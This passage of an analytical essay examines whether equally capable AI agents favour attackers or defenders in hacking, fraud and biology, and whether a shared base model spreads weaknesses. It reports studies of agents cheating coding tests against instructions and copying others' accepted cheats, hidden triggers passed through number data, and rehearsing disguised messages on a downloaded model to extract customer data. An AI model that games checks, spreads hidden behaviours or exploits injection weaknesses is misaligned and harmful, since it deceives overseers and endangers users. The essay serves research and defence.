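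The short lag between closed and open-weight models supports LeCun's claim that nobody stays far ahead for long, but it also means that criminals get the technology quickly. His argument is a good reason to expect that bad actors won't have superior AI, but a weaker reason to expect that they will lose. Real police succeed mostly through numbers, legal authority and patience, and they usually arrive after the crime, which works when society can survive it and learn from it.

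Christiano also argues that a majority that controls most of the world's resources doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority. It could pass laws, inspect computing centres or refuse to trade. History offers some support for this, since law-abiding people have kept most criminals under control for thousands of years. But the majority has to notice the danger in time and agree on what to do, and a small group with one plan may act before the majority agrees.

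Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, rejects the argument that good AIs would win because there are more good people. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he says an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well. He also thinks the result depends on the offence-defence balance, and that a rogue AI could choose the kind of attack that most favours the attacker. His main example is biological weapons. A majority could therefore have the better AI in nearly every field and still lose in the one the attacker chose. Bengio doesn't estimate how many such fields there are.

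### When copying the attacker doesn't help

Christiano's post lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail. Some, such as a failure to solve alignment, leave people without AI that is both loyal and as capable as their opponent's. Five would still matter if both sides were equally capable: human fragility, persuasion, threats, recklessness and scruples about which methods to use.

Unlike software, people can catch diseases and need food, clean air and a tolerable climate. A misaligned AI could therefore release a disease and suffer much less from it than its opponents, who couldn't threaten it with the same disease. This advantage is smaller when the attacker is a person, who can also catch the disease.

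A criminal can bypass a good agent by persuading its owner. If a criminal convinces a company's finance director that a fake invoice is genuine, a loyal payment agent may correctly carry out the director's instruction to pay it. The ability to commit the same fraud doesn't help the company, which has no wish to defraud the criminal. The company needs an agent that can detect the deception and a director who heeds the agent's warning.

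Threats work best against those who have a lot to lose. If a criminal locks a hospital's records, the hospital may pay because patients could die, while the criminal may care about little that the hospital could threaten in return. A policy of never paying makes such attacks less profitable, but the hospital has to stick to it while its patients are in danger.

Recklessness is even harder to counter by copying it. Suppose an owner gains an advantage by using an untested agent that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. If 99 other owners do the same to keep up, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 - 0.99^100, or 63%. Taylor's theorem is about players who divide a fixed total, but these owners put the total itself at risk. The majority would do better to stop the reckless owner than to compete, but to do that they must again notice the problem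 and agree to act.

Finally, a majority might refuse on moral grounds to spy on everyone or kill suspects, even if doing so would defeat an attacker. This restraint is a disadvantage in any single fight, but it can help over time because people share information and resources more readily with those they trust.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, raised a more general problem. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, while a misaligned AI can plan for its own goals without that handicap. Dai added that people may fail to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano answered that the user wouldn't have to choose each move. The user could ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, and let the AI choose the business. He conceded that people may also hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good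 idea at the time.

The two did not settle the question. Wei Dai's objection applies mainly to an AI that no longer answers to anyone. It has less force in a contest between the company and the criminal, because both agents answer to fallible people. The criminal may misjudge a target or lose patience, just as the company's managers may.

### What defenders may not do, or don't dare to

Some of a defender's scruples are also legal requirements. In the United States, for example, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally forbids a company from breaking into a criminal's computers, even if the criminal attacked first. A private security firm can protect its clients' systems but can do little outside them. The police have wider powers, but usually only within their own country and once they suspect a crime. An army or a secret service can act abroad but risks starting a larger conflict. An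 attacker, by contrast, can steal money and computing power and work from whichever country is least likely to intervene.

Obeying the law limits defenders, but it also lets them borrow money, hire staff openly, and ask banks, internet providers and courts for help. A company also doesn't need anyone's permission to find and repair flaws in its own software. Legal limits therefore hinder defenders most when repairs can't prevent the harm and someone has to stop the attacker before the attack.

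The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an extreme case of rules restricting only one side. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in software security research, the attackers were agents that OpenAI was evaluating. Without human direction, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws in outside systems. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) explains that OpenAI was running the evaluation without the safety filters it uses in its products. Meanwhile, the filters on commercial models delayed Hugging Face's response.

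In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. He expects attacking to be easier than defending in important cases, and defensive AGIs to lack resources. He also thinks people wouldn't trust a defensive AGI enough to let it do what was needed. For instance, a company might not let its agent shut down every server because of a suspicion, while the attacker's agent can act without anyone's approval.

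Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He thinks extreme options are more likely to work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct, but he considers it unlikely that anyone will carry them out successfully. His pessimism depends on attacks succeeding before people can respond. In slower conflicts, owners can approve certain emergency actions in advance and extend an agent's powers as it proves reliable. These measures can reduce distrust, but if attacks are rare and sudden, owners have little chance to learn beforehand whether an agent is reliable.

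The attacker may also have an advantage because winning in one field may be enough. If a misaligned AI could take over the world with a disease alone, excellent cybersecurity wouldn't stop it. If there are five such fields and the defence in each has an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about 77%.

The argument is logically sound, but it doesn't establish that any single field is enough. Many attacks also involve several fields. Someone planning a biological attack may have to steal data, buy equipment, order materials and recruit helpers, and the defender needs to catch only one of these steps. If an attack has five stages, each with an independent 20% risk of exposure, the attacker gets through all of them unnoticed only 33% of the time.

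### Experiments with the same model on both sides

Hacking is the easiest of these fields to test. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams of agents on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for hacking contests. Both teams received identical computers with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own while attacking the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents had full control of their computers, while the attacking agents knew only their target's address.

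Since there were two teams in each match, the experiment produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded more often than attackers when any repair counted as success, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. They lost that advantage when they also had to keep their services running. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the attackers' 28.3% success rate and the defenders' rate on either of the stricter measures. But there were too few matches to establish that the sides were equal. The attackers' true success rate could have been anywhere from 14 percentage points lower to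 22 points higher than the rate at which defenders repaired a flaw and kept everything running.

The stricter measures also count some good outcomes for the owner as failures. In the individual match results, 18 of the 46 teams kept all their services running and had no break-in, but only seven of those had repaired a flaw. The other 11 were safe because the attacker failed. Repairs didn't visibly improve a team's chances. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 computers with a repaired flaw and 5 of the 21 without one. Some attackers probably broke in before the repair or used a different flaw, and a flaw that is easy for a defender to find may also be easy to exploit.

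The agents often did more harm to their own side than to the other. Twenty-one teams lost points because a service went down, while 13 suffered a break-in. Defending agents frequently changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Twelve matches were draws, and only 3 of the 11 wins came from capturing the other team's hidden text.

The balance also seemed to vary with the type of flaw. Attackers broke in on 8 of 16 attempts when the computer would run commands hidden in a user's input. When the flaw was in how the computer handled uploaded files, defenders noticed a flaw in 7 of 8 attempts and attackers broke in only once. These numbers are too small for firm conclusions. People also had to redirect some of the agents, and 15 minutes was probably too short for complicated attacks. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software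 they tested and recommends that defenders adopt such software.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested attack and defence on 25 real open-source systems containing 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a flaw without being told where it was and proving it with a working attack, exploiting a flaw from a full description, and repairing a flaw. A repair counted only if a known attack stopped working and the software still passed tests of its normal functions.

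Two of the models appeared both in a commercial coding agent and in a simpler scaffold that the researchers had built. Success rates were, in per cent:

| Model and scaffold | Find a flaw | Exploit a known flaw | Repair a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in OpenAI's Codex CLI | 12.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| o3 in the simple scaffold | 0.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
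| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the simple scaffold | 5.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 |

With the commercial scaffolds, agents were much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. With a simple scaffold, the same models were about equally good at both or slightly better at exploiting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing code help with repairs but may hinder an attack. If so, the offence-defence balance depends on the scaffold as well as the base model, and a defender can shift it by choosing a better scaffold.

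The high repair scores came from agents that already knew what was wrong. An owner who starts with no information has to find the flaw first, which o3 in Codex CLI did 12.5% of the time. If it then repaired 90% of the flaws it found, it would fix about 11% of all the flaws. An attacker who also started with no information would have a working attack on 12.5%, so the two would have almost equal success rates.

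Refusals may also have lowered the exploit score. Codex CLI with o3 refused 14.1% of the time. If it refused exploit tasks at the same rate, removing those refusals would raise the exploit score from 47.5% to roughly 55%, still well below the repair score. However, each repair had to block only the attack the researchers had written, and another attack might still have worked.

### From finding a flaw to closing it

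Both experiments used models from the first half of 2025, and agents have since become much better at this work. *SoK* reports that by November 2026, agents had found and confirmed flaws in real software at an expert level without human help. These agents used restricted models, public models and, within months, open-weight models. In one case, a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of an agent that anyone can buy.

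Agents are not always as good at repairing flaws as they are at finding them. They repaired flaws at an expert level only with models that developers restrict to selected partners. Public models were capable but less reliable, and *SoK* infers, but does not demonstrate, that open-weight models are at a similar level. A criminal and a small company that download the same model may therefore both be able to find flaws at an expert level, but the company also needs a model that can fix them. Repairs are harder partly because they must also leave everything else working, whereas an attack is confirmed as soon as it succeeds.

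Defending agents can also watch for intruders. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites later tests in which such agents cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. Alias2-mini, a small model that a company can run on its own computers, protected the systems as well as a leading model did, and in one complex test it detected the attacker ten times faster. This would help organisations with little money, but alias2-mini seems to come from Alias Robotics, so the comparison needs independent checking.

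The time it takes to install repairs matters between equals too. If an attack on a newly discovered flaw takes an average of A days to arrive, the repair takes an average of R days, and each is equally likely on any day, then

chance that the attack comes first = R / (R + A)

Suppose that writing the repair takes 2 days, testing and installing it takes 28, and building the attack takes 10. The attack comes first 75% of the time. If equally good agents write the repair and build the attack ten times faster, the attack takes 1 day but the repair still takes 28.2, and the attack comes first 97% of the time. The attacker gains more from the same improvement because AI can do nearly all of the attacker's work, while the defender has to wait for people and machines to test and install the repair. If the company's software updates itself within half a day, the repair takes 0.7 days and the attack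 comes first 41% of the time.

There are few good public figures on how these times changed during 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI is helping to make attacks faster and larger, but that its effect on their number is unknown. People are recording more attacks, but better detection could also explain the increase. The clearest recent evidence is the test in which GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox from published fixes. That test measured cost and success under controlled conditions, not how quickly criminals do the same.

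Defenders have other disadvantages. An attacker can accept an agent that fails most of the time, but a hospital or power company needs a reliable one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI tools for such work. AI also makes it easy to waste defenders' time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a language model can write a convincing but false report of a flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to reject it. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in the fixes they offer to software projects. In that research, attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automatic checks caught only about 62% of the flaws.

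*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should use attacking agents on their own systems. The company would then be in the favourable position described at the start of this section, because it would find and repair most of the flaws the criminal's agent could find. This helps less when the owner can't repair the flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points to organisations with little money and old systems, which face better attackers but can't use AI defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more hopeful and believes AI can improve security overall if defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers do.

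In hacking, equally capable agents can make the contest fairly even, or even favour the defender, if the defender searches for flaws before the attacker does and installs fixes quickly. A defender who installs fixes slowly is likely to lose more often, even with the same agent as the attacker.

### Persuasion and fraud

LeCun expects AI assistants to protect people from manipulation. He thinks people will deal with the digital world through assistants that read everything first, so a propaganda system would have to get past an assistant at least as smart as itself. The assistant would filter out the message like spam before its owner saw it.

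Bengio is more worried. He cites a Swiss study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had personal information about the person it was trying to convince. He asks what would happen if someone fine-tuned such a model on millions of conversations to make it better at changing minds. That fine-tuning would be a form of capability training, and a company that runs a popular chatbot would have much more of the necessary data than a lone criminal.

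An equally capable assistant has an advantage over a human target because it doesn't get lonely, frightened or greedy in the ways fraudsters exploit. But it can't be too suspicious, or it will block real messages from banks and relatives. Suppose it stops 99% of fraudulent messages, and 1% of the people who receive the rest fall for them. A criminal who sends a million messages still finds 100 victims. Automated messages cost so little that one ransom or stolen pension can pay for them all.

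Good assistants should therefore reduce fraud and propaganda considerably without stopping them entirely. They protect only people who have them and follow their advice, and a user can override the assistant if they trust a caller more.

### Biology

In a biological attack, the two sides need different materials and different amounts of time. Bengio argues that an attacker can develop a weapon in secret and release it all at once, while defenders start looking for a cure only after people have fallen ill. The disease spreads exponentially in the meantime, so a slower response leaves far more people infected. If 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every five days, about 100,000 have caught it after 50 days and 100 million after 100 days.

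Better AI can speed up only part of that response. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the time in between. A model that could design a vaccine in an hour would have saved less than two days of those eleven months, unless it also shortened the trials or helped to build factories.

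The attacker faces physical obstacles too. Even with a correct design, someone has to obtain the materials, grow the organism and spread it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to spread anthrax and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. AI can help with advice and troubleshooting, but an agent's capability doesn't translate directly into harm as long as attackers depend on laboratories and suppliers.

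Fear of the consequences also restrains many attackers. Bengio thinks states have rarely used biological weapons mainly because a disease can infect the people who release it, and may mutate so that their cure stops working. That risk should deter most governments and criminals, who want to survive and profit, but not a group that wants to die or a misaligned AI, which can't fall ill.

If an attacker releases a dangerous and contagious organism, the defender is probably at a large disadvantage even when both sides have equally capable AI. The best ways to prevent harm either come before the release or don't depend on designing a cure. Suppliers can screen orders for genetic material, health services can test sewage for unfamiliar diseases, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and keep vaccine factories ready. A supplier that recognises a dangerous sequence can refuse the order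 even if the customer has the better model.

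## Does a shared base make the other agents easier to attack or corrupt?

An attacker whose agent is no better than anyone else's may still benefit from the shared base. The criminal in the example has a copy of the model that the company's agent runs on, and the two copies are likely to fail on the same inputs. Suppose one disguised message in 10,000 would get the company's agent to hand over customer data. The company would probably notice someone trying thousands of messages on its live agent. The criminal can instead try 10,000 on the downloaded copy, with a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 - 0.9999^10,000), and then send only that one to the company's agent.

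A message that corrupts one agent may also work on every other agent with the same base. Suppose that 100 companies use agents, and that each base model has an independent 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that attackers discover this year. If every company uses a different base, about five will have such a flaw, and there is almost no chance that all 100 will. If they all use the same base, there is a 95% chance that none has the flaw and a 5% chance that all do. The average is five companies either way, but a country can cope with five break-ins more easily than with 100 in the same week. Attackers would also search harder for a flaw that lets them into 100 companies, although more defenders would be looking for it too.

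The company's instructions, scaffold and later training affect how its agent reacts, so a message that fools the criminal's copy may fail on the company's agent. How much this protects the agent depends on how many of the base model's mistakes remain after these changes.

### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong. Without this restriction, two good models would seem alike just because both were usually right. The results covered 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

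When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing among the wrong options. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. Having the same developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for other differences between the models. Having the same architecture (network design) raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

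A shared base may have a larger effect than a shared architecture, because models with the same architecture may not share any parameters. Meta built Llama 3.2 90B, which can read images, on its text-only Llama 3.1 70B, and when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But Meta left the language parameters unchanged when it added image reading, so this pair is a poor guide to agents whose owners have retrained them heavily.

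Better models also make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models on Helm, and 5 points more often on Hugging Face. Agents built on different strong models may therefore share many blind spots. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

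Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is mistaken, and a wrong exam answer isn't a security flaw. The results are more directly relevant to companies that use one agent to check another's work. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, the graders were too generous to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they accepted answers that were wrong in the same way as their own. A checking agent is therefore likely to miss some of the errors made by an agent built on the same base.

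### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base may also let one agent change another that trains on its output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on the rest. The second model began to name owls as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned them. They called this effect subliminal learning. As a control, they repeated the test with a second model built on a different base. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of numbers from GPT-4.1, which did not pass the preference to a Qwen model.

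Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain the difference. Let both models start from the same parameters, and let the first model's training change them by a small amount Δ_T. On some unrelated input, its output then changes by about JΔ_T, where J is a table of how much each output shifts when each parameter changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the first model's, its parameters change by

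Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the two changes together, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |JΔ_T|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the first model's direction, unless the first model's output on that input hasn't changed at all. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that this works because both models have the same J at a shared starting point. If they start from different parameters, the student has its own J, and the product can be positive or negative. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the first step near the shared start, while real fine-tuning takes many steps. Moving partly in the same direction also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait.

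Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which parts of a shared base matter. They used versions of Pythia, a small model with 160 million parameters, that differed in their random starting parameters, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. They counted how often a student trained on the numbers became more likely to name the chosen animal than every student trained on ordinary numbers, and how large the increase was in those cases:

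| What the two models share | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base therefore makes the effect far stronger but isn't strictly necessary. The advantage disappeared when students learned from the first model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its finished text. The preference then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the ones for the animal's name, and when Tang and colleagues removed the names, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one. An attacker who publishes text for others to train on wouldn't release the probabilities anyway.

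Subliminal learning is also unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models with the usual method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues report that a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same standing instructions as in training, but only 13% without them. They also concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a technique that trains only a small addition to a model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues partly corrected that conclusion. With about 26,000 examples, a student named cats 87% of the time after training with the smallest LoRA addition and 3% after full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data. Owners who use LoRA to save money may therefore be more exposed than those who use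 full fine-tuning.

Dubiński and colleagues passed on more worrying traits than a fondness for owls. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on its number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others, so a hidden trigger can pass through numbers. In another test, they altered a teacher so that it cheated in nearly every game against a chess program. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the unaltered model. In both tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The French trigger also passed through the numbers alone, but more weakly and with 50 times as much data.

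Skills can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27% to between 44% and 60%, depending on which parameters they trained, closing between a quarter and a half of the gap with its teacher. A student built on a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. In principle, a criminal whose agent has the same base as the company's could copy part of the company's specialised training by collecting its agent's ordinary answers and training on them. But counting letters is much simpler than hacking, and nobody has shown that hacking skills would pass this way.

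### Does phantom transfer need a shared base?

Draganov and colleagues gave the name phantom transfer to a related effect, in which a preference passes through ordinary written answers after a filter has removed every mention of it. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, looked for it in agents. The training data were about 1,000 invented records of agents using tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one set in which the agents sometimes did harmful things, such as shutting down another agent's program, and then removed every harmful action to produce a second set. It also wrote a third set that was harmless from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set and put it in a fictional situation where it could leak confidential information:

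| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful records | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. But harmless records from the same writer produced 10.9 points of the 20-point increase, so only about 9 points come from the instruction to include harmful behaviour. Some of the 10.9 points may be the kind of unintended misalignment that harmless agent training can cause.

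None of this required a shared base, since Gemini and Claude wrote the data and Llama learned from it. Dixit didn't test a student built on the same base as the writer, and the effect might be stronger in that case. Phantom transfer may also work differently from subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues cite follow-up work on Draganov's data, in which people and language models could often recognise the hidden preference by reading the text closely. A student from any model family could learn from such traces. Dixit found nothing suspicious in the names of the tools, but the choice and order of actions may still have contained such traces.

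The result is narrower than it looks from the headline number. The leaking test repeated a single scenario 1,000 times. Blackmail stayed below 3% with every dataset, and no model schemed in a separate set of tests. For a company that buys training data, the practical lesson is to filter the data and also test the finished agent, whichever model wrote the data.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

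An agent can also corrupt others without any training if they read its work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

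Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then read those cheats still cheated.

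Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These teams and networks all ran on one model, so they can't show whether a shared base helped the cheating spread. In later experiments, Vaid showed an accepted cheat to other models. One cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, also copied it. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So the cheat could spread between models with different bases, but Vaid didn't run teams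 that mixed models.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model until it habitually tricked the program that graded its code, then gave its work to 14 other models as examples. An untrained copy of the same base model cheated in at most 0.6% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85%, depending on the number of examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69% to 77%. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%, although it cheated more often when it could try again after failing. The results show that a weak agent can corrupt a much stronger one from another family. They don't show that a shared base protects agents, because the untrained Qwen model may have lacked the skill to copy the trick.

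Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat should spread. Suppose that each agent sees k examples that passed the grader. Let a be the chance that it produces a successful cheat when one of them is a cheat, and u the chance that it solves the task without seeing any. Each round then multiplies a small share of cheats by about

R = k × a / u

and cheating spreads if R is above 1. With five examples and an a of 10%, R is 0.6 on an easy task that agents solve 80% of the time, so cheating dies out. On a hard task that they solve 30% of the time, R is 1.7 and it grows, because there is less honest work to crowd it out.

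Something similar has happened outside such controlled tests. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that an agent found how to make a proof checker accept false proofs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that passed exploits to each other on a message board, but cautions that they may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

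Hubinger expected closely related systems to coordinate easily, and these agents did pick up bad behavior from one another. But this depended more on which model was reading the text than on whether it shared a base with the model that wrote it.

### One repair for every agent

A shared base also helps defenders. Anti-refusal training can leave a model's other abilities almost unchanged, so the criminal's agent probably keeps many of the base model's weaknesses. Just as the criminal can rehearse an attack on his own copy, the company can look for these weaknesses on its copy and set traps that are likely to fool the criminal's agent. None of these experiments tested this defense, and a criminal who suspected such traps could switch to another base model.

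A defence that works on one copy should also work on most others. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But if the automatic check had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that a brief warning also works against ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt and pass on. In teams of six coding agents, the belief that AI should dominate people spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among copies of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a short warning to the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune. If 100 companies use one base, a single team can write and test such a warning for all of them, whereas with ten bases the tests have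 to be repeated for each one. Each company still has to install the warning.

### Is a mixture of bases safer?

A mixture helps most when agents check the same thing and any one of them can stop it. An attack then gets past two agents only if both miss it:

share missed by both = m × c

where m is the share of attacks that the first agent misses and c is the chance that the second misses an attack the first has missed. Suppose that m is 10%. A second agent on the same base might miss 90% of the attacks that fooled the first, so 9% would get through. An agent on a weaker but different base might miss only half of them, and then 5% would get through. The weaker agent is the better second check even if it is worse overall, though it will probably raise more false alarms. Kim and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect too much from this, because c can be high even for models from different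 companies.

If each agent guards a different entrance, mixing base models can make an attack more likely to succeed. Suppose a trick has a 5% chance of working on a strong base and a 20% chance on a weaker one. The attacker gets in 5% of the time if both agents use the strong base, but 24% of the time (1 - 0.95 × 0.8) if one of them uses the weaker base, because fooling either agent is enough.

Agents that work together fall in between. A mixed team may include a model that refuses to cheat, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. When Hu and colleagues had one agent combine the work of four others, including a cheater, the final version almost never contained a cheat if an honest agent's work had also passed the grader. But a weaker model solves fewer tasks honestly, which raises R, and it may introduce tricks that stronger models copy. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideas to become distorted faster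 in a mixed population, but they didn't test this.

Using a variety of base models reduces the risk that everything fails together. Suppose half of the 100 companies moved from the strong base, which has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, to a weaker one with a 20% chance. The expected number of companies with a flaw would rise from 5 to 12.5, but the chance that all 100 had one would fall from 5% to 1%, or somewhat more than 1% if the two bases tend to share flaws. Each company that moved would quadruple its own risk, while most of the benefit would go to others. Companies will therefore tend to choose the same strong model unless a government or an insurer gives some of them a reason to choose another.
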